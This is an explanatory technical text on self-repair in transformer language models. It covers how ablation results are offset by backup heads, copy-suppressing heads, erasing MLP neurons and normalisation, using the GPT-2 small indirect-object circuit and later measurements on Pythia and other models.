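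Averaging the repaired share across tokens is awkward. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 on one token, of which the network restores 0.3, and a direct effect of 0.01 on another, where the logit ends up 0.2 higher than expected. The repaired shares are 0.3 and 20, so the second token dominates the average even though the head has little direct effect on it.

| Way of averaging | Repaired share |
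|---|---|
| Average of the two percentages (30% and 2,000%) | 1,015% |
| The same, with each percentage capped at 100% | 65% |
| Total repair divided by total direct effect | 50% |

Rushing and Nanda capped the percentages and used only the top 2% of tokens when they estimated one source of repair. They warn that capping changes what the average means. An average of 30% could mean that the network restores 30% of the loss on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Dividing total repair by total loss avoids extreme values but still hides how much repair varies across prompts, so a plot of individual prompts is more informative than any of these methods.

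### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study, suggests that the repaired share depends heavily on network size. The researchers tested six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the indirect-object task. All six chose the right name on at least 99% of prompts. The researchers then removed heads that find the right name in the text and raise its logit. Because the same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, they adjusted the ablation to remove a direct effect of about 0.8 from each model. They measured the result on 2,000 new prompts.

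| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Change in the logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models favoured the right name slightly more after losing heads that support it. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that these heads are useless or harmful. Among the three larger models, more than half of the damage reached the output in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and about two-thirds did in the other two.

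The share of the loss that a network recovers also depends on how much the experimenter removes. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest heads, which removed 1.3 to 3.7 logits depending on the model, the smallest model recovered about 80% of the loss and the largest about 29%.

In another experiment, weakening the heads by storing their weights at very low precision, rather than ablating them, produced the same pattern. The share of the lost direct effect that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In OPT, a family of models from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

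The evidence for a trend with size is limited to one task and one trained model of each size, and the error bars reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. Pythia and OPT are also old models. Gupta and colleagues found self-repair in the more recent Llama 3.1 8B, but they did not compare model sizes. The 32% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model does not contradict the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of about the same size, because they removed whole layers and tested factual recall.

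Later components can react even when the repaired share is low. In the 12-billion model, the direct effects of the remaining heads rose by only 0.07 in total, not counting two heads that work against the right name. Gupta and colleagues then froze the 34 heads that had accounted for most of the positive response in earlier tests. The loss at the output grew from 0.58 to 0.88, so these heads had been preventing a further loss of 0.30. The total rise may have been small because other heads changed in the opposite direction and cancelled most of the gain, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

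The difference was even larger in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. With both the responding heads and the two opposing heads frozen, the ablation lowered the logit difference by 1.77, twice the direct effect it removed. Self-repair is a net figure, and here it seems to combine a lot of repair with a lot of breakage. Freezing the suspected responders can separate the two, which the formula alone cannot do.

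Further training can change how much a network compensates for removing a single head. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's formula to L9H9, the name-copying head in GPT-2 small, while fine-tuning the network on indirect-object prompts. Self-repair grew steadily with training until it changed abruptly. A measurement therefore applies only to the version of the network tested, and an experimenter who fine-tunes the network needs to measure again.

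Some compensation happens inside an attention head, where a comparison based on the head's output cannot detect it. The head gives every earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If two positions hold the same information and the experimenter removes the score of one, its weight moves to the other and the head's output stays the same. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, looked for such cases in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They found cases in every input, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The counts depend on the thresholds they chose for identifying a case.

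Researchers have also found self-repair outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined networks that make predictions from tables of data. It compared the prediction read out immediately after a damaged layer with the final prediction, rather than calculating direct effects. Performance often dropped at first and recovered in later layers, but in TabPFN(2.5), one of these networks, it typically did not recover from damage to the early layers.

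*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds a control that the language-model studies lack. Because a network might react the same way to any disturbance of a given size, the study compared ablations in an image-recognition network with meaningless changes of the same size in the same place. Compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

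### How the choice of ablation affects the result

The value used to replace a component's output can create apparent self-repair. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation could raise the right token's logit even when the head's direct effect on that logit was positive. No later head or MLP layer could have caused this. Zero ablation had shrunk the residual stream, so the final normalisation scaled up what remained. They suggest either freezing the normalisation factor or avoiding zero ablation.

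Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a broader criticism. They argue that zero, mean and resample ablation all change a component by an amount that the experimenter has not chosen. They tested this on true and false versions of the same statement, and measured each intervention on a scale they call the dose:

dose = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter inserts, m is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the value from the opposite statement.

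Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 3 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, far beyond the false statement's value. If the activations are 3.2 and 2.8, the midpoint is still 3, but zeroing the neuron gives a dose of −15. Zero ablation is therefore a much stronger intervention on the second pair than on the first.

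Ahmad and colleagues applied doses to neurons that carry the true-or-false verdict in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tracked 81 later units, mostly single neurons. For doses between −1 and 1, 68 of these units changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose. Of those 68, 52 shifted to offset the change and 16 shifted in the same direction as it. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at other doses fairly well.

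If this pattern is general, some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda found may come from the ablation rather than the network, because each replacement value gives a different dose. The absolute amount of repair would vary with the dose even if the repaired share stayed the same. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off, so a very strong ablation could also make the repaired share look smaller than it is. The experiment covers a single task, and the researchers chose the later units for their connection with words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is not an estimate for whole networks.

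Using the direct effect as a baseline can also bias the measurement. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream when nothing is ablated. In five of seven open model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added, and the reversal grew or shrank with the previous layer's contribution. In such a network, a layer's direct effect can overstate how much of its contribution reaches the output. Ablating the layer also reduces the reversal, and the formula counts that reduction as self-repair. GPT-2, which much of the circuit literature studies, is one of the two families without this pattern, so results from it may not carry over to newer networks.

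### What partial repair leaves visible

Self-repair makes ablation less reliable, but Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit maps can still be useful despite a good deal of it. A map only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and they think a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large reduction in the measured effects would rarely change which ones stand out. McGrath and colleagues likewise expect automated ablation to remain somewhat informative, because compensation is usually incomplete.

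Suppose an experimenter ablates components one at a time and keeps only those whose removal lowers the logit by at least 0.2.

| Component | Direct effect | Share repaired | Measured loss | On the map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 70% | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 70% | 0.15 | No |
| C | 0.3 | 0% | 0.30 | Yes |
| D | 1.5 | 100% | 0 | No |
| Each of 100 others | 0.02 | 0% | 0.02 | No |

Component A stays above the threshold even though the network compensates heavily for its removal, because A is much more important than the 100 minor components. B falls below the threshold while the weaker C stays above it, only because the network compensates for B and not for C. A lower threshold would recover B, but no threshold would recover D, even though D has the second-largest direct effect.

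Measurements on single heads suggest that the strength of repair varies widely between components. Ablation may therefore rank components in the wrong order, which would not happen if repair were equally strong everywhere. This makes ablation least reliable for deciding whether components near the threshold belong in the circuit.

Complete repair is a more serious problem, and it seems to be most common under the conditions in which researchers usually map circuits. Rushing and Nanda found that repair was incomplete on average over ordinary text, but they caution that it can be complete or excessive on narrow sets of prompts. On the indirect-object prompts, which are one such set, removing the three main name-copying heads of GPT-2 small did little damage, and the three smaller Pythia models lost no performance on average when Gupta and colleagues removed similar heads.

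Compensation also causes problems for automated methods that remove components one after another. McGrath and colleagues point out that ranking components by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact network works. A very important component can rank low because others compensate when it is removed, so an algorithm that starts with the lowest-ranked components may remove it early. The remaining components then compensate for its absence, and every later test will overstate their importance in the intact network.

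Comparing each component's direct and total effects takes little extra work and can reveal components hidden by backups. In the example, it would reveal D, which has a direct effect of 1.5 and a total effect of zero. The comparison misses a component that works only through others and has a perfect backup, because both of its effects are close to zero.

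## The name-mover heads of GPT-2 small and their backups

Researchers first found backup heads in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. Together, these heads find the names in the text, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

### From the repeated name to the answer

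The table shows what each class of heads does with "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
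| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also reveals where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
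| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, they measured each head's direct effect on the logit difference, which revealed the name movers and the negative name movers. They then tested whether the name movers copy names. They passed a name's vector through each head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name, and checked which tokens scored highest. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

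The negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that L10H7 does the same in ordinary text, attending to a word that has appeared before and lowering its score when earlier components already predict it.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and this comparison determines where it attends. The S-inhibition heads influence the name movers' queries. When they corrupted only this connection, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The link is serial because the name movers can copy any name but depend on earlier heads to select the right one.

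The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name "John" itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts built to change one signal or both. An inverted signal points to "Mary" instead of "John". The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Name signal | Correct position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
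| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here a correct signal counts as 1, an inverted one as −1 and an unrelated name as 0. The two signals therefore combine roughly as in an additive gate, and the position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in their outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did.

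If the network relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should produce more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the network gave the wrong name the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

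The map covers only attention heads, and the MLP layers keep running in all the circuit tests. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The map therefore shows how information about the names moves through the network but omits some of what the task requires.

### Knocking out the name movers

Every class contains several heads, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they might have missed some. To check, they ran the knockout described above, in which removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over prompts that contained three unrelated names. (Averages over ordinary indirect-object prompts would have preserved useful information, such as the fact that a name occurs twice.)

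Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching in the damaged network. Heads that had contributed slightly to the right answer were now the main contributors. The negative name movers did less harm, and L10H7 began to help. The researchers selected the eight heads that now most strongly supported the right name and did not already belong to another class, using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary.

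These eight heads do not all behave alike:

- L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 resemble the name movers
- L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both
- L11H2 attends more to the first "John" and favours that name
- L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of what it attends to

The order of the layers also limits which backups can respond to the knockout. Heads in the same layer all receive the same input, so L9H0 and L9H7 cannot respond to the loss of L9H6 and L9H9, or of L10H0 in the next layer. Their outputs stay the same, and only the final normalisation can change their effect on the logits. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of the two name movers in layer 9, and only the two backups in layer 11 can respond to the loss of all three. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by the size of their effect after the knockout, not by how much it had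 grown, so the list includes L9H0 and L9H7 even though they are parallel contributors rather than dormant backups in the strict sense.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. But dropout cannot fully explain self-repair. The Pythia models were trained without it, as McDougall and colleagues note, yet the smaller ones compensated completely for the loss of similar heads in the 2026 measurements described above.

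### Testing the circuit for missing parts

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and measured the logit difference. It differed from the full network's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the network's performance.

A simpler circuit, without the backups and the negative name movers, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full network's, so by this measure it was more faithful than the full circuit. The effects of the two omissions probably cancel, as described above. Choosing between the circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore mean choosing the one that omits every backup.

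The completeness test compares the circuit with the full network after the same knockout. If F is the average logit difference and K is a set of heads in the circuit, then

incompleteness(K) = |F(circuit without K) − F(network without K)|

A complete circuit should have a low score for every choice of K. A circuit that includes only one of two interchangeable chains is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If K is that whole chain, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, while the network still works using the other chain, so the score is high.

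The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues used three ways of choosing K:

1. They drew sets at random.
2. They removed one whole class at a time, such as all the name movers.
3. They built sets one head at a time, each time drawing ten heads at random and adding the one that seemed to expose the largest discrepancy.

Knocking out random sets or whole classes exposed gaps in the simpler circuit, because its performance fell much more than the full network's did. The full circuit had low scores on both tests. But the step-by-step search found sets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and on this test the full circuit did no better than the simpler one.

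These damaging sets mix heads from different classes. One consists of two name movers (L9H9 and L9H6), two induction heads (L5H8 and L5H5) and a previous-token head (L2H2). This mixing makes the gaps hard to interpret, because the score shows that the circuit and the network respond differently to damage but doesn't identify which missing components are responsible. Adding the backups fixed the gap Wang and colleagues knew about, but other gaps remained.

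The minimality test checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. Removing a backup changes little while the name movers are still present, so the backup would fail the test. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the three name movers first, which left a logit difference of 2.11. Removing six of the backups one after another then lowered it to 0.81. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value in at least one such test, though some backups barely reached that threshold.

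### Measuring the hand-off

In 2026, Gong and colleagues remeasured the same heads to test conditional co-ablation, their method of finding backups. They used zero ablation and mainly one sentence template, so their logit difference starts at 2.57 instead of 3.56. The table shows the direct contribution of each group of heads before and after the team removed the name movers.

| | Intact network | Name movers removed | Change |
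|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Logit difference of the whole network | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The network lost direct contributions of 2.52, but the logit difference fell by only 0.28. By the formula for self-repair, the network made up about 89% of the loss. The backups provided only about half of this compensation, and the rest came from other heads, including the negative name movers.

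L10H6 is a typical backup. In the intact network, it directs 0.29 of its attention from the last word to the right name, yet contributes only +0.07 to the logit difference. A researcher might therefore mistake it for a name mover based on its attention, or ignore it based on its direct effect. Removing the name movers raises its contribution to +0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stays near zero. These values match the average for the eight backups. A name mover contributes 0.84 on average, so no single backup of this kind replaces one, and the compensation comes from many small increases.

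The backup heads also compensate more as more name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one by one and measured the harm from ablating a backup at each stage. The average harm per backup rose from 0.05 with all name movers in place to 0.06, 0.08 and then 0.10. The effect of ablating randomly chosen heads stayed close to 0.01.

Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it did when they removed the name movers alone, which confirmed that the backups' response affects the output. This further drop is only about half of the increase in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because other heads compensated for the frozen backups.

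Removing the heads in different combinations shows how well the two groups hide each other.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single effects | Effect of joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single removals. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect is about equal to the sum. Removing only the three name movers together does no more damage than the sum of their single effects (first row), which gives no sign that backups exist. A test for redundancy that covers only components already identified can therefore miss the backups.

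With all eleven heads removed, the logit difference is still about 1.27, and the network gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 71% of prompts, so other components must also contribute to the right answer. Gong and colleagues found two candidates, L11H1 and L11H6, which have the attention and copying behaviour of name movers but are not among the original eight backups.

The serial part of the circuit is much easier to damage. Removing the four S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.31, nearly five times as much as removing the three name movers and about as much as removing all eleven name-moving heads. The S-inhibition heads come before both the name movers and their backups, so the backups cannot fully make up for a missing signal about which name to copy.

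### "Backup" describes a role in one task

Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup name movers also move names on more general text with no ablation, so they aren't only replacements, as the label "backup" might suggest. They do little of this on indirect-object prompts because the name movers have usually already copied the name.

Rushing and Nanda also gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, bypassing everything in between, and the backups began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same information, and that something between them normally suppresses the backups. McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights supports this, since it indicates that backups attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied.

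Some of these heads are also used in other tasks. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer". They found that four heads (L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4) attend to the capital letter of the relevant word and copy it to the output. In the indirect-object task, L9H9 is a name mover, L10H10 is a backup, and the other two are not in the circuit.

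In the acronym task, L9H9 and L10H10 work in parallel. García-Carrasco and colleagues found L10H10 by patching one head at a time, without first removing L9H9. Pruning L10H10 as a mere backup, because the model can still do the indirect-object task without it, would probably make the model worse at acronyms.

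## Identifying what does the compensating

The backup name movers supply only about half of the compensation that Gong and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. In other networks, much of it comes from MLP layers or from the final normalisation step, which has no role in the task.

### Splitting self-repair into parts

Every component adds its own direct effect to the final sum. Anything an ablation does to a logit must therefore appear as a change in those direct effects or as a change in the normalisation that rescales the sum. Rushing and Nanda use this to split self-repair into three terms:

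self-repair = change in later heads + change in later MLP layers + effect of normalisation

They measure the changes in heads and MLP layers using the normalisation factor from the intact run, and attribute the remainder to normalisation.

In a hypothetical example, a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.4, so self-repair is 0.6.

| | Direct effect before | Direct effect after | Change |
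|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Backup head | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| Suppressing head | −0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Later MLP layers | −0.50 | −0.35 | +0.15 |
| Normalisation (remainder) | | | +0.20 |
| Logit of the right answer | | | −0.40 |

The backup head adds more than before, while the suppressing head and the MLP layers subtract less. McGrath and colleagues separate these two kinds of compensation with a toy model. A component x passes on an input signal u, a later component adds f, and the output is x + f. In erasure, f always equals −x. In replacement, f is 0 as long as x works and equals u when x fails. With u = 1, ablating x gives:

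| | f before | Output before | f after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both cases x has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, and f rises by 1. The self-repair formula gives the same result for both, although only replacement preserves a useful output. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to check what the later component contributed before the ablation.

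In the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, the shares of the response that came from later attention layers and from MLP layers depended on the depth of the ablated layer. Changes in later attention layers made up much more of the response when McGrath and colleagues ablated early attention layers. When they ablated layer 22 of 32, the MLP layers' response was the more predictable part, and for layer 23 almost all of the response was a reduction in erasure by MLP layers. Their totals leave out the effect of normalisation because they held the normalisation factor fixed.

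Totals for whole layers can hide opposing changes within them. A change of +0.15 in the MLP layers might consist of +0.60 in some neurons and −0.45 in others. The decomposition also shows where compensation reaches the output but not what triggered it. An MLP layer may respond to the missing head itself or to a backup that has already taken over. Ahmad and colleagues add that direct effects are a less reliable guide further from the output, which they say is why all the compensating components found so far are in late layers.

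### Backup heads

The name movers write their output at the last word of the prompt, and later heads compute their queries from the residual stream at the same position. A name mover can therefore influence where a later head attends. According to McDougall and colleagues, this happens in three steps:

1. In the intact network, a name mover attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the last word.
2. The copy makes the backup attend less to "Mary", so the backup adds little to her logit.
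3. Without the name mover, the copy is missing. The backup attends more to "Mary" and raises her logit.

The backup doesn't need any means of detecting damage, because it responds only to whether an earlier head has already done the job.

The evidence comes from the weights. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the matrix that determines what a name mover writes by the matrix that determines where a later head attends, and applied the product to 141 names. This showed, for each name the name mover might copy, which names the later head would then attend to more. Backups tended to attend less to the copied name, whereas negative name movers attended more to it.

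McDougall and colleagues could not identify which part of the name movers' output holds back the backup heads. They tested the part that raises the logit of "Mary", an obvious candidate because it identifies the name already predicted. They removed this part from the output and passed the remainder to the queries of the later heads, with normalisation frozen. The contributions of most backups hardly changed, so something else in the output must hold them back.

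Gupta and colleagues compared two ways of removing the heads that retrieve the right name. Ablating these heads completely made selected backups contribute more. Removing the heads' output only from the backups' direct inputs left the backups' contributions almost unchanged or slightly lower. The direct connection alone could not account for the backup response in that experiment, so at least part of the signal probably passed through other components.

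Path patching may miss what triggers a backup component. The backup may not respond when one direct connection between it and the primary component is cut, even though it responds when the primary component is removed.

### Copy suppression

The negative name movers compensate in the opposite way, by doing less. Head L10H7 in GPT-2 small, also written 10.7, lowers the scores of words that the network is about to repeat. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and illustrate it with the words "All's fair in love and", where a simple copying mechanism would predict a second "love":

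1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that already occurs in the text.
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, including the correct "war", more likely.

Copy suppression is the head's main function on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions in web text that the head helped most, and 80% of the sample fitted all three steps. They also deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, keeping only the part of its output that lowers the score of the word it attends to, and only when that word was among the 5% of earlier words the network most strongly predicted at that point. The reduced head retained 76.9% of the original head's effect on the network's predictions.

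On indirect-object prompts, earlier heads copy the right answer, so L10H7 lowers that answer's logit. If the name movers are removed, no copy of "Mary" reaches L10H7. The head then attends little to that name and stops lowering its logit.

McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing what the negative heads receive from the name movers with the corresponding output from prompts with unrelated names. Both negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a remaining difference in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

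Backups and copy-suppressing heads thus respond to the same event in opposite ways, and both responses raise the logit difference.

| | When a name mover copies "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When the name mover is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup head | Attends to her less | Raises her logit | Attends more and adds more |
| Copy-suppressing head | Attends to her more | Lowers her logit | Attends less and subtracts less |

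To find each head's share of the repair, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and divided the change in that head's contribution by the total change in all later components:

share = (contribution after − contribution before) / total change in later components

L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. This figure is often a useful rough guide, but it covers two heads in one network on one task, and its denominator excludes the effect of normalisation. It also can't simply be added to the half that Gong and colleagues attribute to the eight backups, because the two teams used different ablations and totals.

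Reduced suppression can compensate only up to a limit, because once a head stops subtracting, there is no suppression left to remove. (L10H7 went slightly further in the original knockout experiment, where it began to help.) Gupta and colleagues saw this limit in Pythia-410M when they removed ten retrieval heads one at a time. The backups' net response grew while copy suppression weakened. By the tenth head almost no suppression was left, so any further repair would have to come from elsewhere.

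When Gupta and colleagues cut only the direct path from the retrieval heads, the contributions of the copy-suppressing heads rose, but those of the backups did not. This fits the three steps above, in which a suppressing head reads the earlier prediction from the residual stream.

Copy-suppressing heads can compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has lowered a word's score, L11H10 has less to suppress. Ablating L10H7 leaves that score higher, so L11H10 suppresses the word more. A single ablation can therefore understate a head's importance, whether the head supports an answer or works against it.

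### Erasing neurons

MLP layers can compensate in much the same way. In the example above, a later component responds to an earlier one's x by subtracting 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

Anti-erasure requires the later component to depend on the earlier one. Suppose instead that a third component, before both of them, causes one to add x to the logit and the other to subtract 0.7x. This network looks identical to one with anti-erasure until the experimenter intervenes. Ablating the component that adds x then leaves the subtraction in place, so the logit falls by the full x.

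Rushing and Nanda looked for the compensating neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They ablated L10H11, a head just before that layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which the layer repaired the most. On each token, they picked out the neuron that compensated most. In the intact network, this neuron usually lowered the right token's logit, and after the ablation it lowered that logit less. The layer as a whole often raised the logit strongly, so measuring the whole layer would not have revealed any erasure.

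A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated L30H8 on the tokens where the head had its highest direct effects. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They also observed, without calculating a summary figure, that a handful of neurons frequently accounted for most of the layer's total repair.

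Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across the four models they tested, about 60% of the neurons in the last layer hardly changed, while the other 40% made small changes that largely cancelled out. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that compensated most accounted for only about half of the total change in the layer, counting increases and decreases alike. The strongest compensating neurons in that model were mostly erasing neurons, but in Llama-7B, on average, only the single strongest was an erasing neuron.

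The neurons that compensate also differ between prompts. For L10H11 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each selected token. No neuron appeared in more than 16% of these lists. This may be because different neurons lower the scores of different groups of words, so the neurons that react depend on which word the ablated head was supporting.

Freezing the neurons that do the erasing on one prompt may therefore not stop the compensation on another. Freezing the whole MLP layer avoids this problem, but it also blocks the many small changes in both directions, so the result no longer measures erasure alone.

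### Normalisation

Even if no later head or neuron reacts, ablating a component can change the scale of the final vector. Before the unembedding, the network divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Let v be the final stream and L the direction that raises the right token's logit. Leaving out constant terms, the logit is

logit = (v · L) / S

Now suppose that the experimenter ablates a head in the last layer of a network where attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so that no component comes after it. The ablation changes the head's output by h and the normalisation factor from S to S′. The new logit is

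new logit = ((v + h) · L) / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

because ΔDE, the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale, is (h · L) / S. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the logit is 12, S/S′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5, the result is

Δlogit = 0.02 × 12 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27

The head contributed 0.5, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.27. The other 0.23 is self-repair, even though no remaining component has changed its output. Removing the head makes the residual stream about 2% shorter, so dividing by its length enlarges every remaining contribution.

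A slightly larger change in length can reverse the sign of the result. Rushing and Nanda note that zero-ablating a single head in the last layer can shorten the residual stream by around 5%. In the example, S/S′ would then be about 1.053 and the logit would rise by 0.1.

Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream because components often push in similar directions. If the head's output points partly along the rest of the stream, removing it takes away some of the stream's length. A replacement output from an unrelated prompt is unlikely to point the same way, so it doesn't fully restore that length. Rushing and Nanda expect more shortening when the head has a high direct effect, since other components are then probably supporting the same token.

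They compared three kinds of ablation on L11H2 in Pythia-160M, a head they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, they counted how often ablating it reduced S and so enlarged the remaining logits.

| Ablation | Share of tokens on which S fell |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Resample | 90.66% |

Resample ablation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zero ablation tends to change the length most, but how much more depends on the head. For one head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, it changed the scale much more than the other methods did, while for another, all three had similar effects.

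Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this as a sign that normalisation matters rather than as a precise measurement, because it averages the capped percentages described above. The estimate is a share of the direct effect, not of the self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and the network repairs 0.6, of which normalisation supplies 0.3, then normalisation restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

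The size of the effect also depends on the output measure. When the measure is a difference between two logits, the scaling multiplies only that difference. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.24 to a logit of 12, but only about 0.07 to the average logit difference of 3.56 on indirect-object prompts. Normalisation is therefore less likely to explain strong self-repair in that task than in measurements of a single logit.

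Freezing S removes this source of repair from a measurement, and so does studying a network without normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025) used fine-tuning to remove every normalisation layer from the GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.03 in the largest model, GPT-2 XL. The direct effects in these networks are exact, and any self-repair must come from heads or MLP layers. But fine-tuning can change how much a network compensates, so the results may not carry over to the original models.

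### Mechanisms that are useful without damage

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that training had prepared networks to compensate for missing parts. The effect of normalisation made them more cautious, because it follows from the arithmetic of rescaling and doesn't require any part of the network to serve as a backup.

Copy suppression is also useful in the intact network. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", for example, L10H7 helps by lowering the score of another "Adobe" when the next word should be "passwords". Compensation for missing name movers looks like a side effect of this role.

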